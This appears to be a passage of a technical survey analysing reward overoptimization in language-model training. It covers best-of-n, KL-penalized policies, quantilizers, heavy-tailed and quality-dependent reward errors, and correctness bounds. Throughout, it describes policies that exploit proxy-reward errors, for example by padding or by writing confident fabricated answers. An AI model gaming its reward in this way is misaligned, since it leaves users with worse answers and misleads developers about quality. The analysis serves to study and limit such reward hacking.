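Under the theorem, for any bounded, non-negative true reward, the average true reward either changes monotonically with θ or has exactly one turning point, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem covers best-of-n, the KL-penalized optimum and best-of-Poisson, a variant introduced in the same paper that sets the number of draws to one plus a Poisson random number. When proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, best-of-Poisson needs at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence than the KL-penalized optimum to reach the same average proxy reward. The theorem does not cover soft best-of-n, which draws n outputs and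 picks one at random with probabilities proportional to exp(λU).

The paper's worked example fits the theorem. Proxy rewards are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the true reward at proxy reward x is proportional to x¹²·(1 − x), which rises over the lowest 92% of scores and falls to zero over the rest. Under best-of-n, the average true reward is proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)). It peaks equally at n = 12 and n = 13, then falls back to the reference policy's level at n = 156.

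As stated, the theorem is too strong. A counterexample is world A with a fourth type of answer, which the reference policy writes once in a hundred million times and which has a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of 10. (Adding 5 to every true reward makes them all non-negative and changes nothing else.) The KL-penalized optimum satisfies both conditions, but its average true reward has two turning points. It peaks at 0.27 near λ = 1.9, falls to about −4.4 near λ = 7.5, then climbs to 4.3 by λ = 12 and approaches 10 as λ increases further. Best-of-n behaves the same way, but takes tens of millions of draws to recover.

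The gap is in the last step of the proof. Khalaf and colleagues write the derivative of the average true reward as the average of V(x) times the derivative of log p_θ(x), a product that changes sign at most once as x increases. They then apply a classical theorem on how often an average can change sign as θ varies. That theorem applies to averages of a fixed function, but their product changes with θ.

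The conclusion does hold for best-of-n and the KL-penalized optimum if m itself turns at most once. For best-of-n the reason is visible in the sum above. Going from n to n + 1 draws changes the average true reward by

Σ (m(u_{k+1}) − m(u_k))·F_kⁿ·(1 − F_k).

If m rises and then falls, the positive terms come from lower scores, where F_k is smaller. They therefore shrink faster than the negative terms as n grows, and once the total is negative it stays negative. The smooth rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured matches what we would expect if m has a single peak. Other proxies may not have such an m, so a single peak is a further assumption about how U and V relate.

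The assumption matters in practice because Khalaf and colleagues use the theorem to justify a tuning method, HedgeTune. The method uses pairs of proxy and true rewards to solve for the amount of optimization at which the true reward stops changing. If m changes direction more than once, that point may be a minimum or a minor peak. HedgeTune also needs ground truth, which in their main test came from a gold reward model that scored 12,600 answers to each prompt. In runs where the true reward rose and then fell, HedgeTune found the peak. When the proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout, the best choice was to leave the reference policy unchanged.

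### Where the assumption has to hold

A sufficient assumption must constrain how U and V behave together on the outputs that optimization makes common, not only where the data were collected. With best-of-n at n = 1,000, more than 99% of selected outputs come from the top 0.5% of the reference policy's scores, so changing m below that point would have almost no effect on the result. In an experiment with 60,000 summaries of a single post, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the proxy only among its highest scores. Even when this affected just the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50. By that point, ordinary best-of-n picks an output from the top 5% of scores 92% of the time.

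Loosening the KL constraint without limit produces a policy that puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest proxy reward. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) treats this limiting policy as a good indicator of whether overoptimization occurs. In world A, this policy's true reward is −5. Even when the limiting policy does well, true reward can still fall as the constraint is loosened, as the four-type example shows.

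Reward models are usually weakest on responses that the training set hardly covers. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) attributes overoptimization to the policy's move towards such responses.

Actual reinforcement learning requires a stronger assumption than either condition. Best-of-n and the KL-penalized optimum preserve the mix of outputs at each score, which is why m stays fixed. A training run adjusts shared weights from a limited number of samples and is not guaranteed to preserve that mix. Suppose that 99% of the reference answers with a proxy reward of 1 are sound, with a true reward of 1, and 1% are padded, with a true reward of −1. Then the average true reward at that score, m(1), is 0.98, and best-of-n keeps the proportion at 99 to 1 for every n. A training run that learned to score 1 by padding would end with a true reward of −1 at that score, even if m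 under the reference policy never decreased.

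## The view that reward errors behave like independent noise

The case for optimizing a proxy without any limit is strongest if the reward model's errors are unrelated to the quality of the answers. Annotators get tired, misread an answer or click the wrong button, and the reward model learns from a limited sample of their choices. If the resulting errors affect good and bad answers alike, an answer with a very high score probably benefited from a favorable error, but it is probably also good. Formally, the assumption is that the true reward V and the error X are statistically independent under the reference policy, so that among the policy's answers to a given prompt, the error has the same distribution at every level of true reward.

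If the error is independent of the true reward, neither best-of-n nor the KL-penalized optimum, if it exists, is worse on average than the reference policy. The higher an output's true reward v, the more likely its score v + X is to pass any given threshold. Giving more weight to higher scores therefore shifts probability towards higher true rewards, whatever the distribution of the error. Showing that more optimization keeps helping requires further assumptions about the error.

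### The KL-penalized optimum under independent error

Let p(v) and q(x) be the densities of V and X under the reference policy. The KL-penalized optimum multiplies the probability of each output by exp(U/β), up to a constant, so the joint density of V and X becomes proportional to

p(v)·q(x)·exp((v + x)/β)

= [p(v)·exp(v/β)] · [q(x)·exp(x/β)].

The density of V is therefore p(v)·exp(v/β) / E₀[exp(V/β)].

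The error no longer appears, so optimizing V itself with the same β would have given exactly this distribution of true rewards. V and X also remain independent under the new policy, so the covariance of U and V equals the variance of V, and the average true reward never falls as β decreases.

The error still limits the gain in true reward, because part of the policy's KL divergence from the reference goes toward raising X. Suppose that V and X are normal with mean 0 and variances 1 and 4. At the optimum, V averages 1/β and X averages 4/β, so only a fifth of the proxy's gain is true reward. The true reward improves at every step, but a policy optimized on V alone could have reached an average of about 2.24/β with the same KL divergence of 2.5/β².

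The derivation also requires E₀[exp(X/β)] to be finite, since otherwise the densities cannot be normalized. For exponential noise of rate 1, which exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ, this expectation is 1/(1 − 1/β) when β is above 1 and infinite otherwise. If V is standard normal, its average under the optimal policy rises towards 1 as β falls towards 1. When β is 1 or less, no optimal policy exists, because the penalized objective can be made arbitrarily high by increasing only the error and leaving V at its starting average. Letting β go to 0 therefore requires E₀[exp(X/β)] to be finite for every positive β, which holds for normal and bounded errors but not for exponential ones.

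### How the tails decide the limit

*Catastrophic Goodhart* contains three theorems about what happens to V in the limit of strong optimization. (The first three theorems in the same paper concern KL divergence under heavy-tailed error and do not assume independence.)

According to Theorem 4, the average of V at the KL-penalized optimum grows without limit as β goes to 0 if X and V are both light-tailed, V has no upper bound and U has a continuous distribution. The printed statement omits independence, although Kwa and colleagues write elsewhere that the theorem requires it. Without independence, the statement is false. For example, let V be standard normal and X = −2V. Both are light-tailed, but U = −V, so the average of V at the optimum falls to −1/β. The printed proof doesn't fix this, because its last step assumes the claim to be proved, that the average of V is infinite in the limit.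 The factorization above proves the result when X and V are independent and all their exponential averages are finite, because lowering β then multiplies the odds of a high V over a low one without limit.

Theorems 5 and 6 use a different model of optimization. The optimizer picks at random among outputs whose proxy reward is at least t, and t increases. Both theorems assume that X and V are independent and that V has a finite mean.

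- Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed error. It assumes that X is *subexponential*, which means that when the sum of two independent draws is very large, almost always only one of them is large. It also assumes that the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, in the sense that t^p·P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to 0 for some p > 1. The average true reward of the selected outputs then returns to the reference policy's average.
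- Theorem 6 covers very light-tailed error. It assumes that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to 0, so that each further point of error is relatively rarer than the last. If V has no upper bound, the average true reward of the selected outputs grows without limit.

The results differ because the error distribution determines how much a higher true reward improves an output's chance of passing a proxy-reward threshold. At a threshold of 10, an output with a true reward of 2 needs an error of at least 8, and one with a true reward of 0 needs an error of at least 10. If the error is standard normal, the better output is about 80 million times as likely to pass. If the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², the better output is only 1.56 times as likely to pass, and at a threshold of 100 it is only 4% more likely. Under the second distribution, nearly every output that passes a very high threshold does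 so because of one very large error, so its true reward is typical of the reference policy.

Exponential error falls between the two theorems. The table gives the limits when V is standard normal.

| Error | P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) for large t | Average true reward in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | falls to 0 | grows without limit |
| Exponential, rate 1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| Exceeds t with probability 1/t² | rises to 1 | 0, the starting average |

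Kwa and colleagues called the last outcome "catastrophic", though under independence it can at most cancel the gains. They also simulated best-of-n with independent draws of the true reward V and the error X, for n up to 65,536. The standard deviation of V was twice that of X in all but one setting, so most of the ordinary variation in scores came from the true reward. With normal errors, the true reward rose throughout. They also paired two distributions of V with three heavy-tailed distributions of X. In five of the six pairs, the true reward began to fall at an n of around 100 or 1,000, and in the sixth it kept rising until about the largest n. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, selection never noticeably raised the true reward.

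El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) reached similar conclusions in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* by studying how the proxy and the true reward correlate among the top-scoring fraction of outputs. When the true reward V is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the average true reward rises to a plateau as selection gets stricter. With an average error of 0.1, the plateau is at 0.90, and selecting more strictly than the top 10% does not increase it. When V and the error are both normal, the correlation among top scores falls towards zero very slowly, and the average true reward keeps rising, so a vanishing correlation does not prove that optimization has stopped working.

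With a bounded true reward and a power-law error, the average true reward rises as selection gets stricter, then drops back to its starting point. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough stopping rule from the correlation ρ between the proxy reward U and the true reward V over all outputs. Under this rule, developers should keep at least the top fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of outputs. With a correlation of 0.99, they can select no more strictly than the best 14%, and selecting the best 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is far too cautious when V also has a power-law tail. In one example, where the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the true reward's, the average true reward starts to decline only when developers select about the top one in four million outputs. If the true reward has a heavier tail than the error, extreme scores mostly reflect extreme true reward, and stronger optimization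 works better.

They also computed a case with log-normal error, which is heavy-tailed, and an evenly spread true reward. The true reward rose, fell and then rose again to a new high, but they could not prove this and warned that the computation might be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, the average true reward must eventually return to its starting value, because the case meets the conditions of Theorem 5.

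### Log-concave noise and finite amounts of optimization

Developers stop at a finite n or a positive β, so a result about the limit is only somewhat useful to them. For best-of-n, it is enough that the conditional mean m(u) never decreases. When the error is independent, m(u) never decreases if the error's density is *log-concave*, meaning the logarithm of the density curves downwards or is straight. Normal, uniform and exponential densities are log-concave, but heavy-tailed densities are not.

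To see why this is enough, compare two true rewards, v and a larger v′. The density of a score u is q(u − v) for the first and q(u − v′) for the second. As u increases, the logarithm of the ratio q(u − v′)/q(u − v) changes at the rate

(log q)′(u − v′) − (log q)′(u − v).

The slope of a concave function never increases, and u − v′ is the smaller argument, so this difference is never negative. Higher scores therefore shift the odds towards v′, the larger true reward, for every pair of true rewards. This is the monotone likelihood ratio property.

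In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) called one signal about an unknown quantity more favourable than another if everyone who prefers larger values would choose the quantity's distribution given the first signal over its distribution given the second, whatever the distribution was before the signal. He proved that higher signals are always more favourable exactly when the likelihood ratios are monotone. Here the signal is the score, so m(u) never decreases under log-concave noise, whatever the distribution of V. If the noise is not log-concave, there is some distribution of true rewards for which a higher score is less favourable than a lower one. Milgrom proved a similar result for intervals of signals, which implies that under log-concave noise, raising a cut-off score never lowers the average true reward of what passes.

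Light tails are not a substitute for log-concavity. Suppose that V is standard normal and that a glitch adds 10 points to one output in a thousand, regardless of quality, while all other scores are exact. The error is independent and bounded, so it has a very light tail. At n = 100, best-of-n has an average true reward of about 2.3, because most batches contain no glitch and the best answer is selected. At n = 3,000, a typical batch contains about three glitched outputs, one of which is selected, and the average is only about 0.9. As n grows further, the batch contains more glitched outputs and the average rises again. Theorem 6 correctly predicts this eventual rise but does not predict the fall before it.

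The KL-penalized optimum has no such dip. Because of the factorization, its average true reward in this example is 1/β, which rises steadily as β decreases. Independent error with finite exponential averages is enough for steady improvement under the KL-penalized optimum, but best-of-n also needs log-concavity to guarantee steady improvement for every distribution of V.

### A proxy that is a correct posterior mean

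Optimizing the proxy can also be safe without independent errors if each output's proxy reward is its *posterior mean*, the expected true reward given all the evidence that went into the score. Outputs with a score of u then have an average true reward of u, so the conditional mean m(u) = u rises with the score. Under best-of-n or the KL-penalized optimum, the average true reward therefore equals the average proxy reward.

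Raw estimates lack this property even when they are right on average for each option. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies decision makers who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. This favours options whose estimates happen to be too high, so the chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate. A passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the average shortfall as about 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates for three options and about two for thirty.

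As a remedy, Smith and Winkler proposed specifying a prior distribution for the true values and a model of the estimates' accuracy, then ranking the options by posterior mean. This shrinks all scores by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged if they are equally noisy, but can change the ranking if some are noisier than others. Suppose the true value V is standard normal, and one answer scores 4 with a noise variance of 1 while another scores 6 with a noise variance of 4. Their posterior means are 2 and 1.2, so the answer with the lower raw score is the better choice.

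A proxy can also be safe to optimize in expectation when its errors are not independent of true value. An ideal reward model, which scores each answer by the posterior mean of its true value V, has an error X that averages zero at every score. The covariance of X and V is therefore −Var(X), so independence fails whenever the model makes any errors. The model tends to overrate bad answers and underrate good ones because it pulls its estimates toward the average.

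The prior and the accuracy model are hard to get right. The prior has to match how often outputs of each quality occur for the prompt, and the accuracy model has to be right for the highest-scoring outputs, which are the ones optimization selects. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates features of the prior, such as the spread of true values, from the data. This helps if the noise level is known from elsewhere. Otherwise, scores with a total variance of 5 fit a true reward of variance 1 with independent noise of variance 4 just as well as a true reward of variance 4 with noise of variance 1. The posterior mean for a score of u is 0.2u in the first case and 0.8u in the second.

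A wrong prior can make extra options harmful. Suppose a player wants to pick the coin most likely to land heads. One coin is known to land heads 60% of the time. Ten others are fair, but the player thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely for each of them, and tosses each one twice. Someone with the correct prior would ignore the tosses and pick the known coin. This player instead estimates that any coin that landed heads twice has a 75% chance of heads, and prefers it to the known coin. With one fair coin on offer this happens a quarter of the time, and with ten it happens about 94% of the time, so the player nearly always picks a worse coin.

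Even a correct posterior mean protects only against *expected* loss. In the three-type example, the rare answers are worth −5 in world A and 2 in world B. If the developers' well-founded probability for world A is p, a posterior-mean proxy scores the rare type at 2 − 7p. When p is above 1/7, this is less than the 1 point for a good answer, and best-of-n avoids the rare type. When p is 0.1, the rare type scores 1.3, and strong optimization returns it almost every time. This is the better choice on average, but there is a 10% chance that nearly every answer is worth −5. Drawing more answers does not average out the errors, because they share a cause.

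### When the error depends on quality

Independence is somewhat plausible for annotators' accidental mistakes, but a reward model also misjudges answers because of features of the text, and these are often related to quality. A fabricated answer, for example, is bad but can score highly because it sounds confident. A bounded scale can also break independence, since graders who mark answers out of 10 cannot overrate an answer that deserves a 10. Kwa and colleagues write that independence "seems to be violated in practice".

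The simplest dependent case is one in which V and X are jointly normal with mean 0. The conditional mean is then a straight line through the origin, with slope

Cov(U, V)/Var(U) = (a + c)/(a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of V, b is the variance of X and c is their covariance. With variances of 1 and 4, the slope is 0.2 if c = 0, exactly zero if c = −1, and −0.25 if c = −1.5. In the last case the tails are as light as before, but the KL-penalized optimum has an average true reward of −0.5/β, which falls from the start and has no lower limit.

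We cannot tell from the proxy scores alone which case applies. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the proxy reward is normal with variance 2, and optimizing it lowers the true reward. The proxy reward has the same distribution if V and the error are independent and each has variance 1, but then the slope is 0.5, so optimization raises the true reward.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, set out to drop the independence assumption and concluded that for light-tailed goals and errors, dependence does not change the nature of the effect. In their normal case, the true reward grows without limit as the threshold on the proxy rises, with the slope given above, even though the correlation between the two among top scores goes to zero. They call this combination "benign". But their result assumes that the variance of V exceeds the variance of X, which already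 rules out a negative slope. The slope is negative only if c is below −a, and the size of a covariance can't exceed √(a·b), which is less than a when b is less than a. Some negative covariance even brings the slope closer to 1. If a = 4 and b = 1, the slope is 0.8 at c = 0 and 1 at c = −1, which is the covariance when the proxy is a posterior mean of the true reward.

Whether V varies more than X depends on the prompt. For a question that the reference policy nearly always answers well, V may hardly vary, and most of the spread in scores may come from the reward model's stylistic biases. Still, the normal case is a mild threat, because a straight line has the same slope everywhere. With c = −1.5, the overall correlation between U and V is about −0.35, which developers would notice in a few hundred ordinary labels. A straight line also can't produce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues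 measured in 2022, which requires a nonlinear dependence.

### Unbiased, light-tailed errors that still mislead

Independence can't be replaced by the weaker assumption that the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. A footnote in Kwa and colleagues' paper gives a counterexample in which the true reward V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is therefore exact for the best and worst outputs and noisy only for mediocre ones. The table compares this error with independent error of variance 4.

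| Score u | m(u), independent error | m(u), footnote example |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 0.77 |

An output can score 4 because its true reward is that high or because a mediocre output received a large positive error, and under the reference policy the second case is about 150 times as common. Mild selection still works better than it does with independent error. Outputs that score above 1.5, about 23% of the total, have an average true reward of 0.70, compared with 0.57 for independent error. For outputs that score above 4, the average is 0.32, compared with 0.98. Removing the noise from the best outputs makes strong optimization much worse because they lose the chance of a large positive error, which mediocre outputs still have.

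The footnote gives the limit of the average true reward as 0, but the calculation gives 1. At extreme scores, almost all outputs are mediocre ones with enormous errors. Among these, outputs with V close to 1 need the smallest errors to reach a given score, so m(u) rises towards 1. The example still serves its purpose, because the true reward stays bounded, whereas with independent error of the same kind it would have grown without limit.

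A version of the factorization for dependent errors explains what has gone wrong. Under the KL-penalized optimum, the density of V is proportional to

p(v) · exp(v/β) · E₀[exp(X/β) | V = v].

If the errors are independent of the true reward v, the last factor is a constant. If they are instead normal with mean 0 and a variance s(v) that depends on v, the last factor is exp(s(v)/(2β²)). The effect of true reward on the log-probability grows with 1/β, but the effect of error variance grows with 1/β², so under strong enough optimization the policy favours whichever level of true reward has the most variable errors.

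Suppose that half of the reference answers are good, with a true reward of 3 and an error variance of 1, and half are poor, with a true reward of 0 and an error variance of 4. As β falls, the share of good answers rises from 50% to 82% at β = 1, returns to 50% at β = 0.5 and drops to about 1% at β = 1/3. Normally distributed errors that average zero for both kinds of answer thus produce a curve with the same shape as those from 2022.

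Kwa and colleagues suspect that those curves arise because reward errors depend on quality. Their measurements suggested that reward models have light-tailed errors, so overoptimization should not have occurred if errors were independent of quality. They allow for other explanations, such as OpenAI's reward models having heavier-tailed errors than the open models they tested. They also suggest looking for reward models whose errors lie in directions unrelated to human preferences, so that high error would no longer come with low quality.

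The problem can occur even when the error has the same variance at every level of true reward. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an example in which the error also has mean zero at every level, but has a thicker power-law tail where the true reward is lower. As the proxy rises, the average true reward goes to minus infinity. A lighter tail can also make the outcome worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi analysed a case in which the true reward is positive, with an average of 1, and outputs with a lower true reward tend to have larger errors. Independent errors with equally heavy tails would return the true reward to its average of 1, but here it falls to 0, the lowest possible value, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter.

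For the KL-penalized optimum, the formula also shows how much dependence is tolerable. If exp(v/β)·E₀[exp(X/β) | V = v] never decreases as v increases, the optimized policy is at least as good as the reference. With zero-mean normal errors, this condition requires that whenever a lower level of quality has a larger error variance than a higher one, the difference in true reward is at least the difference in variance divided by 2β. In the example with good and poor answers, both differences are 3, so the condition holds for β ≥ 0.5 and fails below that. As β approaches 0, the extra error variance that the condition allows at a lower level of quality also approaches 0.

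## The view that staying close to the reference policy is enough

Developers can also limit how far the policy moves from the reference policy, without assuming anything about the shape of the proxy's error. A reward model learns from the reference policy's outputs, so it should be roughly accurate on them, and a policy that writes similar outputs should have few errors to exploit. The strength of this guarantee depends on how we measure distance. With several distance measures, such a limit bounds the damage that a bad proxy can do, but guaranteeing a gain also requires quantifying how well U tracks V on the reference policy's outputs.

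The bounds below hold for every policy within the stated distance, whatever method produced it. They therefore apply to real training runs, which the condition on the conditional mean m(u) does not cover.

### Limits on how likely any output can become

The strictest approach limits how much more likely any single output can become. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which ranks the reference policy's outputs by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. No output's probability exceeds π₀(y)/q, so for any cost c(y) that is never negative,

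E_π[c] = Σ π(y)·c(y) ≤ (1/q)·Σ π₀(y)·c(y) = E₀[c]/q.

Suppose one in a million of the reference policy's outputs is harmful, and each harmful output does 10,000 units of harm. The policy's average harm is then 0.01 units per output. A quantilizer with q = 1% makes no output more than 100 times as likely, so its average harm is at most 1 unit, even if the harmful outputs score highest on the proxy. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, so its average harm is at most n times the reference policy's.

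In world A, where one reference answer in a thousand is rare, top-scoring and worth −5, a quantilizer with q = 10% returns a good answer 99% of the time. Its average true reward is 0.94, better than best-of-n achieves at any n. With q = 1% the average drops to 0.4, and with q = 0.1% it is −5. If we count each rare answer as a loss of 5, the average loss rises from 0.005 under the reference to 0.5 at q = 1%, a hundredfold increase, which is the maximum under the bound.

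The bound limits harm but does not guarantee any gain. It is useful only if the reference policy does little harm on average and the developers know roughly how much.

### What a limit on KL divergence guarantees

The formula for the KL-penalized optimum implies that E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀) is never larger than β·log Z. With β = 1 and any function f in place of U, this becomes

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π‖π₀) + log E₀[exp(f)].

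Call V *sub-Gaussian* with scale s if E₀[exp(t·(V − E₀[V]))] is at most exp(s²t²/2) for every t. A normal distribution with standard deviation s meets this condition exactly, and any true reward that stays between 0 and 1 meets it with s = 1/2. Setting f = t·(V − E₀[V]), dividing by t and choosing the best t gives a limit on how far the average true reward can rise. The same steps with −V limit how far it can fall, so

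|E_π[V] − E₀[V]| ≤ s·√(2·KL(π‖π₀)).

If s = 1, a divergence of 0.5 nats can change the average true reward by at most 1 point, and a divergence of 4.5 nats, the most that best-of-256 can produce, can change it by at most 3. Shifting a normal distribution by δ standard deviations gives a divergence of δ²/2 nats, so a policy can reach the limit in either direction. A KL limit therefore caps the loss and the gain equally, so it is not a reason on its own to expect a gain.

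### Heavy tails and KL divergence

The last bound needs light tails. The first three theorems of Kwa and colleagues concern what happens without them.

Theorem 1 applies to any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. For any target M and any ε > 0, there is another distribution whose mean exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the original is below ε. For example, suppose the reference policy's error exceeds t with probability t⁻³ (for t above 1). A new policy could produce errors above t with probability 10/t, while keeping the relative proportions the same among errors above t and among the rest. Errors above t average 1.5t, so the mean error, and with it the mean proxy reward, rises by about (10/t)·1.5t = 15, whatever t is.

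| t | New probability of an error above t | Rise in the mean error | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

The KL divergence is roughly the amount of probability moved times the logarithm of the probability ratio. As t grows, the amount moved falls like 1/t and the logarithm grows only slowly, so the KL divergence goes to zero.

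Theorem 2 is the opposite result for light-tailed distributions. Limiting the KL divergence also limits the mean, and the change in the mean goes to zero as the divergence does. In the example, if V is sub-Gaussian with s = 1, its average can change by at most 0.55 at t = 1,000 and 0.02 at t = 1,000,000. The policy therefore gains 15 points of proxy reward while its true reward barely changes.

Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models. Text generation adds one token at a time, the chosen token determines the next state, and the reward depends only on the finished text. In this setting, if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues combine this with Theorem 2 to show that when the true reward is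 light-tailed and the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, the average proxy reward can go to infinity as the KL divergence goes to zero, while the average true reward ends up no higher than the reference policy's.

If the size of the reference policy's rare failures is heavy-tailed, Theorem 1 also applies to −V, the negative of the true reward. A policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 from the reference could then have a true reward 15 points lower, so the KL limit protects against loss only if V has a light lower tail.

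These theorems show that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues write that with an ordinary penalty the outcome depends on the training dynamics. They think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence both grow without limit, which could let the true reward grow too. They worry more about two other designs. If developers maximize a bounded function of the average proxy reward with a KL penalty, a near-optimal policy gets almost all the available reward with almost no divergence, so the true reward stays near its starting value. If developers instead hold the divergence at a fixed target, the policy has to divide that limited divergence between writing better answers, exploiting the proxy more often and exploiting it more severely. Once the proxy reward is large, the policy increases it most by giving up quality to make the exploits more severe.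 This second argument is a toy model, not a proof. These failures cannot occur if the proxy reward is light-tailed or bounded.

### Penalties that weigh large ratios more heavily

The chi-squared column in the table grows as the KL column shrinks, which suggests penalizing large probability ratios more. The *Rényi divergence* of order α, for α above 1, is

(1/(α − 1))·log E_π[(π(y)/π₀(y))^(α − 1)].

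The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and at α = 2 it equals the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence. As α goes to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, which is log(1/q) for a quantilizer.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, studied proxies whose tails satisfy

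P(|U| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−(t/K)^θ)

for some scale K. A θ of 2 corresponds to normal-like tails, 1 to exponential ones, and anything below 1 to heavy ones. They proved that at a fixed Rényi divergence D_α, the average proxy reward can rise by at most a constant times (D_α + another constant)^(1/θ), plus a further constant. The arbitrarily large rise at small divergence that Kwa and colleagues described for KL is then impossible.

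The theorem has three limitations. Its bound stays above zero even when the divergence is zero, so it is loose for small movements. It excludes power laws such as t⁻³, whose tails are too heavy for any θ. And it limits only the proxy, so it does not guarantee that any of a permitted rise is true reward. The chi-squared divergence does cover the t⁻³ example, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

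|E_π[X] − E₀[X]| ≤ √(χ²(π‖π₀)·Var₀(X))

for any error with a finite variance. Here the variance is 0.75, so a chi-squared divergence of 1 allows the mean error to rise by at most 0.87.

The two groups also reached different conclusions about best-of-n. Zhang and colleagues showed that its Rényi divergence is at most about log n for large n, so the proxy reward grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ), and they concluded that best-of-n avoids severe "catastrophic Goodhart". Kwa and colleagues found that selecting for high scores under heavy-tailed, independent error eventually returns the true reward to its starting average. Both results can hold at once. Suppose that the true reward V is normal and that an independent error exceeds t with probability exp(−√t), so θ is 1/2. The largest error among 256 draws is typically around 31 and grows slowly with n, so the proxy reward stays within Zhang and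 colleagues' bound. But at extreme scores, nearly all of the proxy reward is error. The bound limits how misleading the score can become, but it doesn't establish whether the answers are any better.

A diluted version of best-of-n shows how KL and Rényi limits differ. Suppose a policy returns the best of n outputs with probability 1/log n and a single reference output otherwise. Its KL divergence is at most 1 nat for every n. With the same error, its average proxy reward grows roughly like log n, so the KL limit does not bound the reward. Its Rényi divergence of order 2, however, keeps rising with n. Zhang and colleagues use a selection rule of this kind to show that KL-based bounds fail under heavy tails. They also trained language models on rewards with artificially stretched tails and on rewards vulnerable to adversarial token sequences. In both experiments, higher-order penalties kept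 the proxy closer to the gold reward than a KL penalty did.

### A guaranteed gain from correlation

To guarantee a gain in true reward, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume only that U and V have a positive correlation r over the reference policy's outputs. Let σ_U and σ_V be their standard deviations under the reference policy. Write G for the proxy's gain in standard deviations, (E_π[U] − E₀[U])/σ_U, and D for the chi-squared divergence of π from π₀. Their Theorem 5.1 covers any policy that avoids outputs to which the reference gives zero probability:

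(E_π[V] − E₀[V])/σ_V ≥ (G − √((1 − r²)·D))/r.

The proof takes a few lines. Let u and v be U and V rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and let w = u − r·v. The mean of w under the reference is 0, and its variance is 1 + r² − 2r·r = 1 − r². Its average under π is

E_π[w] = E₀[(π/π₀ − 1)·w] ≤ √(E₀[(π/π₀ − 1)²]·E₀[w²]) = √(D·(1 − r²)),

where the inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz and the average of (π/π₀ − 1)² is the chi-squared divergence. Since E_π[w] equals G − r·E_π[v], rearranging gives the theorem.

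If the correlation is 0.8 and the divergence is 1, then √(1 − r²) is 0.6, and the bound is positive only if the proxy gains more than 0.6 standard deviations. The same inequality applied to u shows that G is at most √D, which is 1 here. At this maximum, the theorem guarantees a true gain of (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, improved the bound by finding the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. We can write v as r·u + √(1 − r²)·e, where e has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with u. The function π/π₀ − 1 has a mean square of D. Of this, G² is already accounted for by its covariance with u, so at most D − G² is left to act on e. The true gain in standard deviations is therefore at least

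r·G − √(1 − r²)·√(D − G²).

With r = 0.8 and G = D = 1, the 2026 bound is 0.8, and the earlier theorem's is 0.5. Both bounds are positive when G exceeds √((1 − r²)·D), so they guarantee a gain in the same cases, though of different sizes. Some true reward with correlation r attains the 2026 bound, so we can't improve it without knowing more than r.

World A has a correlation of 0.77 between U and V. The table shows the guaranteed and actual changes in true reward, relative to the reference policy, under best-of-n.

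| n | 2024 bound | 2026 bound | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 27 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 163 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | −3.42 | −2.89 | −2.89 |

The 2026 bound is exact from n = 27 onwards because, with only three types of answer, world A is the worst case for its correlation. Developers who knew the correlation and used this bound to decide when to stop would stop at n = 27, where the true reward peaks.

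With a less contrived distribution of scores, the guarantee is very conservative. If the proxy reward is normal and r is 0.8, the guaranteed gain from best-of-n peaks at 0.54 standard deviations when n = 5 and disappears beyond n = 21. But if the proxy and true rewards were jointly normal, the true reward would keep rising with n. The guarantee is weaker because it relies only on the correlation, so it must also hold for much worse cases with the same r.

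### Correlation within prompts

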